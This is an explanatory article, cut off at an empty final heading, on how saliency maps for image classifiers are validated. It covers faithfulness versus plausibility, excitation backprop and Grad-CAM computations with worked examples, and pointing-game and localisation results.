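# How saliency maps and other visual explanations of deep networks are validated

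## What a saliency map claims and what validating it means

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image. It scores each location's importance to the output of a neural network, usually one that sorts images into classes such as "boat" or "malignant". Engineers use these maps to debug models, and researchers in medical imaging use them to examine the basis for a computer's diagnosis. The maps take little computation to produce and are easy to read, but checking one is much harder because nobody knows in advance which parts of the image the network relied on. Researchers also disagree about what a correct map would be. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has no consensus on what the maps are for.

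### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel, and puts out one number for each class. In between lie layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

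$a_i = \varphi(\sum_j w_{ji} a_j + b_i)$

The result $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The usual choice of $\varphi$, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels of the training images; the weights then stay fixed. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so its activations still form a grid, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the image.

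*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early source of saliency maps for deep networks, used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. The network had five convolutional layers, then layers in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer before it, and finally 1,000 outputs, one per class.

Those final outputs are the raw class scores. A last step, the softmax, usually converts them into probabilities $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, where $S_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. Either number can serve as the class score that a map explains, but the probability also depends on the raw scores of the other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, boat and car. If both have a raw score of 2, the probability of "boat" is 0.5. If something in the image lowers the car score to 0, the probability of "boat" rises to 0.88, even though the raw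 boat score is still 2. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores to avoid this dependence on other classes.

### What a map claims

An attribution method takes a network, an image and a class and returns a number for every location in the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines these numbers as the contribution, or relevance, of each input value to the prediction. A saliency map is therefore a claim about which parts of the image counted more than others in the network's prediction. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about where the object is.

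Most methods belong to one of four families.

- **Gradients.** The method computes how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and treats a fast change as a sign of importance.
- **Modified backpropagation.** The method also works backwards from the output, layer by layer, but with its own rules for sharing out credit among neurons. Excitation backprop, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced, belongs here: it passes probability downwards through positive weights only.
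- **Class activation maps.** The method adds up the activation grids of a late convolutional layer, each weighted by its importance for the class. The original CAM reads the weights off the classifier's last layer and needs a particular architecture, while Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, derives them from gradients and so works on most convolutional networks.
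- **Perturbation.** The method ignores the inside of the network, covers or alters parts of the image, and records what happens to the score. Occlusion, LIME and RISE all do this in different ways.

Different methods can give different maps for the same prediction, leaving the user to decide which to believe. Some of the difference may come from the question being asked. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". A map that marks the texture of the fur could be a good answer if the alternative is another breed but useless if it is a cat. Most methods explain one class by itself. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) built GALORE, a framework presented in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, to handle "why not" questions as well.

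### Faithful, plausible, useful

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics about small patches and feeds them to a linear model. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above the rest, was fairly close on boats, at 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. But their saliency maps looked quite different. Most of the heat lay on the boat for the network and on the water below it for the Fisher vector classifier.

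Suppose that this second classifier does recognise boats by the water. A map that marks the water is then faithful, meaning that it matches what the model used. It is also implausible, since most people would point to the boat as the evidence for a boat, and a casual viewer would think the explanation method had failed. A map that marks the hull is plausible but unfaithful, and someone who trusted it would not anticipate the sharp fall in performance that Bach and colleagues expect on boats out of the water.

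Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. They consider it dangerous to blur the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge.

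Medical imaging has the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a heatmap may mark a lesion precisely even though altering the lesion barely changes the prediction, and that a faithful map may give a clinician no information about the disease if the model relies on a confounding feature of the scan. In the paper's tests on a breast MRI classifier, most class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, yet the methods differed substantially in measured faithfulness.

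Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, treats it as how far the map overlaps labels that people have provided, which can be a box around the object, an outline of it, or a record of where people looked. Someone must still choose what to label. In a mammogram the lesion is the obvious candidate, but the framework also allows for indirect cues from the surroundings.

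Bach and colleagues inferred from a saliency map that the Fisher vector classifier used the water to recognize boats, but saliency maps are the kind of evidence in question. They did check the mapping method on that classifier by disturbing image regions in order of their supposed relevance, and the classifier's score fell faster than when the order was random. This gives some support to the method in general, but the result is not specific to boats.

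The evidence is better for horses in the same collection, where the heat lay in the lower left corner, on a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, cut the tag out, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are much stronger evidence than any heatmap, but this was a lucky case, because a tag is small and easy to cut out, while the water around a boat can't be removed as cleanly.

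An explanation's usefulness to people is also separate from its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. An accurate map can also be useless if it is too diffuse or too strange for anyone to act on.

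Whether a map is useful also depends on its purpose. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, auditing and supporting human decisions as purposes that call for different explanations. A developer investigating why the boat classifier fails in a dry dock needs the map of the water, while someone cropping boats out of photographs needs the map of the hull and doesn't need to know how the classifier works. Zhang and colleagues had something like the second purpose in mind for excitation backprop. They wrote that their ultimate goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decisions to producing maps sharp enough to locate objects, so it would be unfair to judge their method on faithfulness alone.

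Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded tests give explanations to people doing the actual task, human-grounded tests use people on simplified tasks, and functionally-grounded tests use a formal proxy for explanation quality instead of people.

### Why there is no answer key

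People can check a classifier's predictions against labelled photographs, but they have no comparable labels for checking a saliency map. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that annotations show where an object is, not which evidence the model relies on, which is internal to the model and may not match the annotated region. A box around a boat, for example, is a fair substitute only if the classifier relies on the boat, and the map is meant to show whether it does.

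Experts cannot supply the missing labels either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the interpretation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels. The argument has exceptions, because people can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest of it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did once they had cut and pasted the tag. But it holds in the usual case, where a network is trained on ordinary photographs that nobody has tampered with.

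Even someone who can read every weight and activation in a network can't simply look up which pixels are important, because "importance" has no single meaning. A model with two pixels is enough to show this. Let the score be $3x_1 + x_2$, and let the image have $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The score responds three times as strongly to a change in the first pixel, but the second pixel supplies 5 of the 8 points in the score. Which pixel matters more depends on whether importance means sensitivity or contribution, and both answers describe the model correctly.

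In deep networks, pixels also interact. If the score is the product $x_1 x_2$, with values 2 and 3, then setting either pixel to zero removes all 6 points, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Jacovi and Goldberg observe, without endorsing it, that heatmaps depend on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. Wang and colleagues make a related point by counting unknowns. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 locations, so requiring their importance values to add up to the class score gives one equation for 50,176 unknowns, which infinitely many maps satisfy. Choosing among these maps requires a further principle, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

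Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input. On this view, validating a method means finding out where it is faithful enough for a given use.

### What a convincing picture proves

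Even without an answer key, checking whether some maps look sensible is a poor way to validate a saliency method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this by comparing maps from several common methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so it cannot explain any network's decision. Yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, and the features it marked often coincided with what a person would think relevant to the predicted class. This happens because objects in photographs have outlines, and a viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird sees a bird in the outline and supplies the rest of the explanation.

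A map full of edges can still be right, since a network may well rely on outlines. Bach and colleagues found that their deep network's heatmap for sheep highlighted the animal's border, and they concluded that the network recognised sheep by shape. An edge detector would have marked that border too, but the map left out a human face in the picture, which also has edges, and this supports their reading. The map therefore reflected more than edge detection, but it takes a comparison to see that. Someone who only glanced at it would have accepted the wrong kind of map just as readily.

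Some researchers still give intuition a role. Singh and colleagues cite closer agreement with human intuitions as an advantage of their quality measure over existing ones. For instance, it penalises maps that cover more of the image than the prediction requires. A compact map is easier to use, but it isn't necessarily more faithful, because the network may have used a large area of the image.

### The kinds of test

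Researchers have therefore looked for tests that do not depend on people judging maps by eye, and each kind assumes something different about what a good map should do. The pointing game measures how often the highest point of a map falls on the named object. To test class sensitivity, researchers measure how much the map changes when they request it for a different class. In the parameter randomisation test, they replace the learned weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. Theorists instead define formal requirements for attributions and prove which methods meet them.

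Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in order of importance while recording the class score. Greying out patches makes a photograph out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training images, so other tests retrain the network or fill the gaps more naturally. In planted-evidence tests, experimenters build the data or the model themselves so that they know at least part of the correct answer. Explanations of uncertainty or of contrasts between classes, such as those GALORE produces, need tests that involve more than one class. User studies compare how well people do a task with and without the maps. Researchers can also run several tests on the same explanation methods to check whether the tests rank them in the same order.

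## How excitation backprop and gradient-based maps are computed

Excitation backprop and the gradient-based methods both work backward from the class output, but they differ in what they pass from each neuron to the neurons below it. This difference explains many of the test results in later sections.

### A random walk from the class to the image

Zhang and colleagues started from Selective Tuning, a model of human visual attention in which a search moves down from one output neuron, keeping the most relevant neurons in each layer and excluding the others. This winner-take-all search produces a binary map, so Zhang and colleagues made it probabilistic. Their search starts at an output unit, such as the one for "elephant", moves at random to one of the neurons that feed it, and repeats this step layer by layer towards the image. A neuron's importance is the probability that the search passes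 through it, which the paper calls its marginal winning probability.

The probability of stepping from neuron $i$ down to neuron $j$ is

$P(a_j \mid a_i) = \dfrac{a_j w_{ji}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}^+}$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all the neurons that feed neuron $i$. The weight stands for how much neuron $i$ responds to a feature, and the activation for how strongly that feature is present in this image. A neuron with a negative weight never gets a visit from $i$. If no input has both a positive weight and a positive activation, the walk stops.

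A lower neuron usually feeds many neurons above it (its parents), so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

$P(a_j) = \sum_i P(a_j \mid a_i)\, P(a_i)$

Nobody has to simulate the walk. Once the probabilities in one layer are known, the formula gives those in the layer below exactly. For a convolutional or fully connected layer, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Set the layer's negative weights to zero, which gives $W^+$.
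2. Run the layer forwards on its input activations $A$ with these weights: $X = W^{+\top} A$. These are the denominators in the step formula.
3. Divide the probabilities of the upper neurons by them, element by element: $Y = P_{\text{upper}} \oslash X$.
4. Send the result backwards through the same weights: $Z = W^+ Y$.
5. Multiply by the lower activations, element by element: $P_{\text{lower}} = A \odot Z$.

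Deep learning software already provides the operations in steps 2 and 4, so the method takes little computation. ReLU and max-pooling layers pass the probabilities down just as they pass gradients in ordinary backpropagation.

Excitation backprop assumes that activations are never negative, since a negative activation would produce a negative "probability". ReLU networks meet this condition in their hidden layers. For activation functions that can be negative but have a lower bound, such as tanh, Zhang and colleagues shift the activations so that the lowest possible value becomes zero. (Their printed formula adds the minimum, which would shift tanh the wrong way; presumably they mean its absolute value.) They also assume that a stronger activation means a more confident detection of the neuron's feature.

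Pixels are harder to handle because software usually subtracts an average from them before they enter the network, which makes many of them negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate convolutional layer, add up the probabilities over all channels (the separate activation grids) at each position, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. Maps from high layers are coarse and cover large areas, while maps from lower layers locate small features more precisely.

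### The contrastive version, with numbers

Suppose three hidden neurons with activations (2, 1, 3) feed a class unit through weights (0.5, 1, −1). The products are 1, 1 and −3. Excitation backprop drops the negative one and normalises the rest, so the three neurons receive probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). They then pass these probabilities to two image positions, left and right, in the proportions (0.8, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.7). The plain map therefore has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 at the left position and 0.4 at the right.

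The raw class score in this example, leaving out any bias, is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. The map still distributes a total probability of 1, as it would for a class predicted with high confidence. A plain excitation backprop map therefore shows where the supporting evidence is, but not how much there is.

Plain maps also tend to look alike for different classes. In Zhang and colleagues' example image of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" does not suppress the zebra. To fix this, they give each class unit a dual unit with the same weights but opposite signs, so the dual of the "elephant" unit represents "non-elephant". They subtract the dual's map from the class's map, which cancels the neurons that support both, and set negative values to zero.

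In the example the dual weights are (−0.5, −1, 1). Only the third neuron has a positive weight, so the dual's probabilities are (0, 0, 1) and its map is (0.3, 0.7). Subtracting this from the original map, (0.6, 0.4), gives (0.3, −0.3), and setting negative values to zero leaves (0.3, 0). The right-hand position is now blank, although it held 40% of the supporting evidence. A blank area in a contrastive map can thus be one that the network used, but where the evidence against the class outweighed the evidence for it.

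Computing two full maps would double the work, but one is enough. Write $P_0$ for the starting distribution over output units, $P_1$ for the table of step probabilities out of the top layer, $\bar{P}_1$ for the dual's version of that table, and $P_2, \ldots, P_{n-1}$ for the tables further down. The contrastive map before the cut is

$P_0 P_1 P_2 \cdots P_{n-1} - P_0 \bar{P}_1 P_2 \cdots P_{n-1} = P_0 (P_1 - \bar{P}_1) P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$

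The lower tables depend on the weights and on the activations for this image, but not on where the walk began, so both products share them. The subtraction can therefore happen just below the top, with the difference sent down once. Here the difference is (0.5, 0.5, −1), and passing it to the two positions gives (0.3, −0.3) as before. The cut at zero is not linear, so it has to wait until the end. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* instead makes two passes. The first, with the sign of the last classification layer flipped, computes the contrast at an intermediate layer, and the second computes the map at an earlier layer.

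Both the class and its dual are normalised to start with one unit of probability, however unequal the evidence. If the third weight in the example changes from −1 to −0.001, the class score rises from −1 to almost 2, but the dual still sends its whole unit through the third neuron, and the contrastive map is still (0.3, 0). In a real network with thousands of hidden neurons, no single neuron would usually carry this much, but the overall strength of the opposing evidence still doesn't affect the map. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the subtraction needs this normalisation to work well. Removing it cut accuracy on the harder pointing-game images from 72.3% to 41.6%.

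Subtracting the map for a class unit's dual, a copy of the unit with its weights reversed in sign, does not work with every method. Reversing the weights changes the sign of the gradient but not its size, so maps of gradient size are identical for the class and its dual, and subtraction leaves nothing. The method must treat positive and negative weights differently. Even then, the dual only contrasts the class with "not this class", whereas GALORE handles contrasts with a named rival class.

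### The same rule under other names

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the boat and horse heatmaps described earlier, shares out a quantity called relevance, $R$, in much the same way. One of its rules is

$R_j = \sum_i \left( \alpha \dfrac{a_j w_{ji}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}^+} - \beta \dfrac{a_j w_{ji}^-}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}^-} \right) R_i, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$

where $w^-$ is the negative part of the weight. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the second term disappears and the excitation backprop rule remains. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, point out this equivalence and note that it rests on non-negative activations. Researchers call the rule LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ or z-plus. LRP starts from the class score instead of from a probability of one, but this only rescales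 the map.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a four-step implementation that matches steps 2 to 5 above, and justifies the z-plus rule differently. If a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, one can expand the relevance around a nearby point where it is zero, and the terms of that expansion are the shares that z-plus assigns. The argument requires biases that are zero or negative. It also treats as constant a factor that depends slightly on the activations, so in a deep network the approximation is repeated at every layer. Two derivations offer some reassurance that the rule isn't arbitrary, but neither shows that ignoring negative weights is harmless. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that long chains of z-plus steps converge, which bears on whether the maps depend on the class at all.

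Results reported for LRP don't necessarily apply to excitation backprop. The two methods are equivalent only if LRP uses the z-plus rule in every layer, according to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), and LRP users commonly mix rules. For example, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) used z-plus in most convolutional layers, a rule that counts negative contributions in the fully connected layers, and another rule for the pixels. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method, excitation backprop, with LRP as a competing method.

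### Gradient maps from two choices

Ordinary gradient backpropagation follows the same connections but keeps negative weights and does not normalise. In the worked example, the gradient of the class score with respect to the hidden layer's activations is the weight vector, (0.5, 1, −1). Multiplying it by the activations gives (1, 1, −3), which sums to the score of −1 and keeps the opposing evidence that excitation backprop drops. The two approaches are more similar than they look, since *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that software can compute z-plus as a modified form of gradient times input.

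In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found a common derivation for several methods that leave the backward pass unmodified. It starts from the gradient of the training loss with respect to a convolutional layer's weights. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, this gradient is a sum with one term per position. Each term measures how much its position would contribute to changing the weights in a training step. To make a saliency map, one chooses which kind of layer to extract the terms from and how to aggregate each term, which may be a vector or a matrix, into one number. Rebuffi and colleagues call this "extract and aggregate".

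Let $x_u$ be the activations at position $u$, with one entry $x_{ku}$ for each channel $k$, and let $g_u$ be the gradient of the output with respect to them. For a layer that adds a bias to each channel, the term is $g_u$. For a layer that scales each channel, it is the channel-by-channel product $g_u \odot x_u$. For a $1 \times 1$ convolution, which processes each position separately, it is the matrix $g_u x_u^\top$, which contains the product of every gradient entry with every activation.

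The network doesn't need to contain such a layer at the depth of interest. Adding a bias of zero or scaling by one leaves the input unchanged, so one can imagine a "virtual identity" layer anywhere and work out how training would change it. *There and Back Again* compared maps from real convolutions with maps from virtual ones in its supplement and found an average correlation of at least 94% at every layer tested.

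| Method | Imagined layer | Aggregation | Value at position $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | bias | largest absolute value | $\max_k \lvert g_{ku} \rvert$ |
| Gradient times activation | scaling | sum | $\sum_k g_{ku} x_{ku}$ |
| Grad-CAM, if the gradient is the same at every position | scaling | sum, then negatives set to zero | $\left(\sum_k g_{ku} x_{ku}\right)_+$ |
| NormGrad | convolution | norm (overall size of the matrix) | $\lVert g_u \rVert \, \lVert x_u \rVert$ |

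Rebuffi and colleagues introduced NormGrad, which aggregates with the norm because they wanted a method that works for matrices as well as vectors.

The choices matter even at a single position. Take two channels with activations (2, 1) and gradients (0.5, −1). The gradient method gives the position a value of 1. Gradient times activation gives 0, because one channel raises the score by as much as the other lowers it. NormGrad gives $\sqrt{1.25} \times \sqrt{5} = 2.5$. The 0 correctly measures the position's net contribution, and the 2.5 correctly measures the combined size of its activations and gradients, but NormGrad cannot distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it. Rebuffi and colleagues concede that this makes its maps less class-selective and offer a "selective" variant that removes negative contributions before taking the norm.

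The framework sorts methods but doesn't show which one to trust. It also uses what a position would change in the next training step as a stand-in for what the network used in this prediction, which is slightly odd. The framework is mainly useful because it puts the formulas side by side, which makes it much easier to see where Grad-CAM goes wrong.

### What Grad-CAM averages away

Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradient over all $N$ positions and then uses the averages as weights for the activation grids:

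$\bar{g}_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_u g_{ku}, \qquad M_u = \left( \sum_k \bar{g}_k x_{ku} \right)_+$

To see what the averaging costs, split gradient times activation into two parts:

$\sum_k g_{ku} x_{ku} = \sum_k \bar{g}_k x_{ku} + \sum_k (g_{ku} - \bar{g}_k)\, x_{ku}$

Grad-CAM keeps the first part and discards the second, which is zero everywhere if the gradient is the same at every position. The gradient is constant in this way at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends with global average pooling, where the network averages each channel over the whole grid and feeds the averages to one final layer. The class score is then $S = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{N} \sum_u x_{ku}$, and its gradient is $g_{ku} = w_k / N$ at every position. Grad-CAM therefore discards nothing in this case and gives the same map as the original CAM.

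One layer further down, a convolution and a ReLU lie between the activations and the pooling, and the gradient varies across positions. Suppose one channel has activation 2 at both of two positions, with gradients 3 and −1. Gradient times activation gives (6, −2), so the second position lowers the score. Grad-CAM multiplies the activations by the average gradient, which is 1, so its map is (2, 2) and marks both positions equally.

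Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM's maps get progressively worse in shallower layers, which they attributed to neurons there seeing only small patches and responding to local features. Rebuffi and colleagues agree that early features carry little information about the class, but add that what remains is in how the gradient varies across positions, which averaging removes. The evidence suggests that averaging is part of the cause. When Rao and colleagues ran several methods at every depth of seven networks, gradient times activation improved steadily towards the final layer, whereas Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near it. If early features were the whole problem, the two methods should have changed more similarly with depth.

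Using the last convolutional layer is not quite sufficient either, because some networks skip the pooling and connect each position to the class through its own weight. Grad-CAM then averages these separate weights. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their HiResCAM multiplies gradient by activation and sums over channels, the same formula as in the table, with negatives set to zero for display. They prove that if a network ends in a single fully connected layer, these products at the last convolutional layer are exactly the terms that sum to the class score, apart from the bias. The proof does not cover networks that end in several fully connected layers.

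In Draelos and Carin's experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted bigger and rounder areas than HiResCAM did. Sometimes it made the opposite error and highlighted too little. For one picture, its map was more plausible than HiResCAM's but less faithful. It made it look as if the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the scene.

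### Why the layer has to be controlled

Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last convolutional layer, which gives it an advantage in comparisons. There it explains only how the later layers, often very few, turn that layer's activations into class scores. It treats everything that produced those activations from the image as preprocessing. A gradient map at the pixels has to explain the whole network, so if Grad-CAM scores better, the reason may be that its task is easier.

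Rao and colleagues therefore ran each method at the same layers, a scheme first set out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They put four photographs into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive heat for a class fell on the photograph of that class. At the pixels, gradient times input spread its heat almost regardless of where that photograph was. At the final layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. So did integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. For a network with global average pooling, such as ResNet152, the tie between Grad-CAM and gradient times activation follows from the algebra above.

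Noise is part of the problem with maps computed at the pixels. On the VGG19 network, heavy blurring made integrated gradients at the pixels score higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though integrated gradients was explaining the full network. Blurring raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images from 0.3 to 0.78, so the pixel-level gradients did hold much of the same information as Grad-CAM. It also improved gradient times input on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, a type of layer that recentres activations around zero.

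LRP, using the z-plus rule in most convolutional layers, did well at every depth in these tests. Rao and colleagues suspect this is linked to the scoring, which counts only positive heatmap values and so suits a rule that propagates only positive contributions. Performance also depended heavily on how much extra weight LRP gave to positive contributions, so changing that setting can matter as much as changing the method.

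Comparing all methods at one layer can favor some of them, though, because methods fail at different layers. Zhang and colleagues tested three depths of GoogleNet and found that plain gradient maps broke down at the last one, where contrastive excitation backprop lost only a little accuracy. Gradient maps fail there because, with global average pooling, the gradient is $w_k / N$ at every position. The map is therefore flat, and only the activations contain information about location. Grad-CAM shows the opposite pattern, working better at the last layer than at earlier ones, so the choice of layer partly determines how the methods rank.

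Another approach is to give each method its own best layer. Zhang and colleagues used held-out images to choose layers for excitation backprop, but computed the plain gradient at the pixels in their main comparison. The supplement to *There and Back Again* lists the best layer for each method on the pointing game. On ResNet50, it was the last block for Grad-CAM and plain excitation backprop, but the second of four for the gradient. Across both networks tested, only guided backprop, on VGG16, did best at the pixels. This approach shows how well each method can do when someone tunes it, but not how much of the network each winning map explains. Rao and colleagues' plots of performance at every depth are more informative than either kind of single score.

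The term "last layer" can be ambiguous. In DenseNet-201, *CASE* (2025) compared maps from the final convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active per class, with maps from a late normalisation layer, where nearly all channels were active. The maps from the final convolution were more class-sensitive.

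## Pointing at the right object

Zhang and colleagues tested excitation backprop with what they called the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of each map falls on an object of the right class. The test needs only photographs with labelled objects, and it is now a common way to compare saliency methods. Because people drew the labels, the score directly measures plausibility. Inferring faithfulness from it takes an argument with several steps, some of which fail on known cases.

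### The rules

For each photograph, the experimenter takes a class that annotators have marked in it, such as "chair", and requests the map for that class. The cue comes from the annotation, so the experimenter requests a "chair" map even when the network gave "chair" a low score. If the map's highest point lies on any chair in the photograph, the map scores a hit; otherwise it scores a miss. The accuracy for the class is

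$\text{Acc} = \dfrac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$

and the final score is the average of these accuracies over all classes. Rare classes therefore count as much as common ones. Suppose a method hits on 90 of 100 images with people but on only 3 of 10 images with toasters. Pooling the images would give 93 out of 110, or 85%, whereas the average over the two classes is 60%.

Zhang and colleagues also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that they could compare coarse maps fairly. One competing method, CAM, produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The margin helps most with small objects. A square object 20 pixels wide becomes a target 50 pixels wide, with about six times the area.

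Zhang and colleagues used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07), which marks objects with boxes, and 40,137 images of everyday scenes from COCO, which outlines objects of 80 classes. Many photographs make the pointing game too easy because one large object fills the middle. To measure this effect, they scored a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, without using the network or the picture. It was right 69.5% of the time on VOC07.

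They therefore reported a second score on a difficult subset. An image counts as difficult for a class if objects of that class cover less than a quarter of it and at least one other class is also present. The centre baseline fell to 42.6% on these images. On COCO, which is harder throughout, the baseline scored 27.7% on all images and 19.4% on the difficult ones.

### The 2016 results

Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on three networks. The table gives their results for GoogleNet, on which most methods did best. Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient method that drops negative signals as it passes them back through the network.

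| Method | VOC07, all (%) | VOC07, difficult (%) | COCO, all (%) | COCO, difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

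The contrastive version scored highest on both datasets with all three networks, and with GoogleNet it was the best method for 69 of the 80 COCO classes. Its advantage was clearest for small objects such as ties and remote controls. On CNN-S, an older and shallower network, it narrowly beat the plain gradient on VOC07 (78.7% to 78.6%), but its lead was larger on the difficult images.

Plain excitation backprop did no better than the gradient on VOC07, so most of the contrastive version's gain seems to come from subtracting the map for "not this class". Another experiment supports this. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to deconvolution, its accuracy on the difficult VOC07 images rose from 49.4% to 67.7%, most of the way to contrastive excitation backprop's accuracy.

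### A localisation test with the opposite result

The contrastive version did badly in a second test in the same paper, which was to draw a box around the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, given the object's class. Zhang and colleagues kept every pixel whose value exceeded $\alpha$ times the map's average and drew the tightest box around what remained. They chose the best $\alpha$ for each method using separate images.

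To score a box, they used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

A box counted as an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. The plain version had an error rate of 38.7%, the lowest of the methods compared, and the contrastive version had 57.0%. The gradient (41.6%) and CAM (48.1%) fell between them.

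This is because the pointing game depends only on the map's highest point, while the localization test depends on how well the map covers the whole object. Suppose a dog fills a square 100 pixels wide, and a map marks only its head, in a square 50 pixels wide. The highest point is on the dog, so the map passes the pointing game. But the box around the head covers only a quarter of the dog's box, so the IoU is 0.25, which counts as a localization error. Contrastive maps tend to look like this because the subtraction leaves only the most distinctive part of an object. The plain map covers more of the dog. It would also cover a cat sitting next to the dog, but this has little effect on its score on ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture.

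The tuned thresholds fit this explanation. The best $\alpha$ for the contrastive version was zero, the lowest value available, so its boxes enclosed every pixel with positive heat. Raising the threshold would only have made them smaller.

Both patterns appeared in a third test, on Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs with caption phrases linked to boxes in the image. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million stock photographs with user tags, averaged its maps for the words in each phrase, and used the result to rank candidate regions. The plain version's first choice was right for 28.5% of phrases, compared with 26.2% for the contrastive version. For regions covering less than a quarter of the image, the contrastive version did better, at 21.2% compared with 15.0%. The contrastive version therefore suits a user who wants to find small objects in a crowded scene, and the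 plain version suits one who wants to crop out the main subject. Neither result shows which map better reflects the network.

### Reruns on other networks

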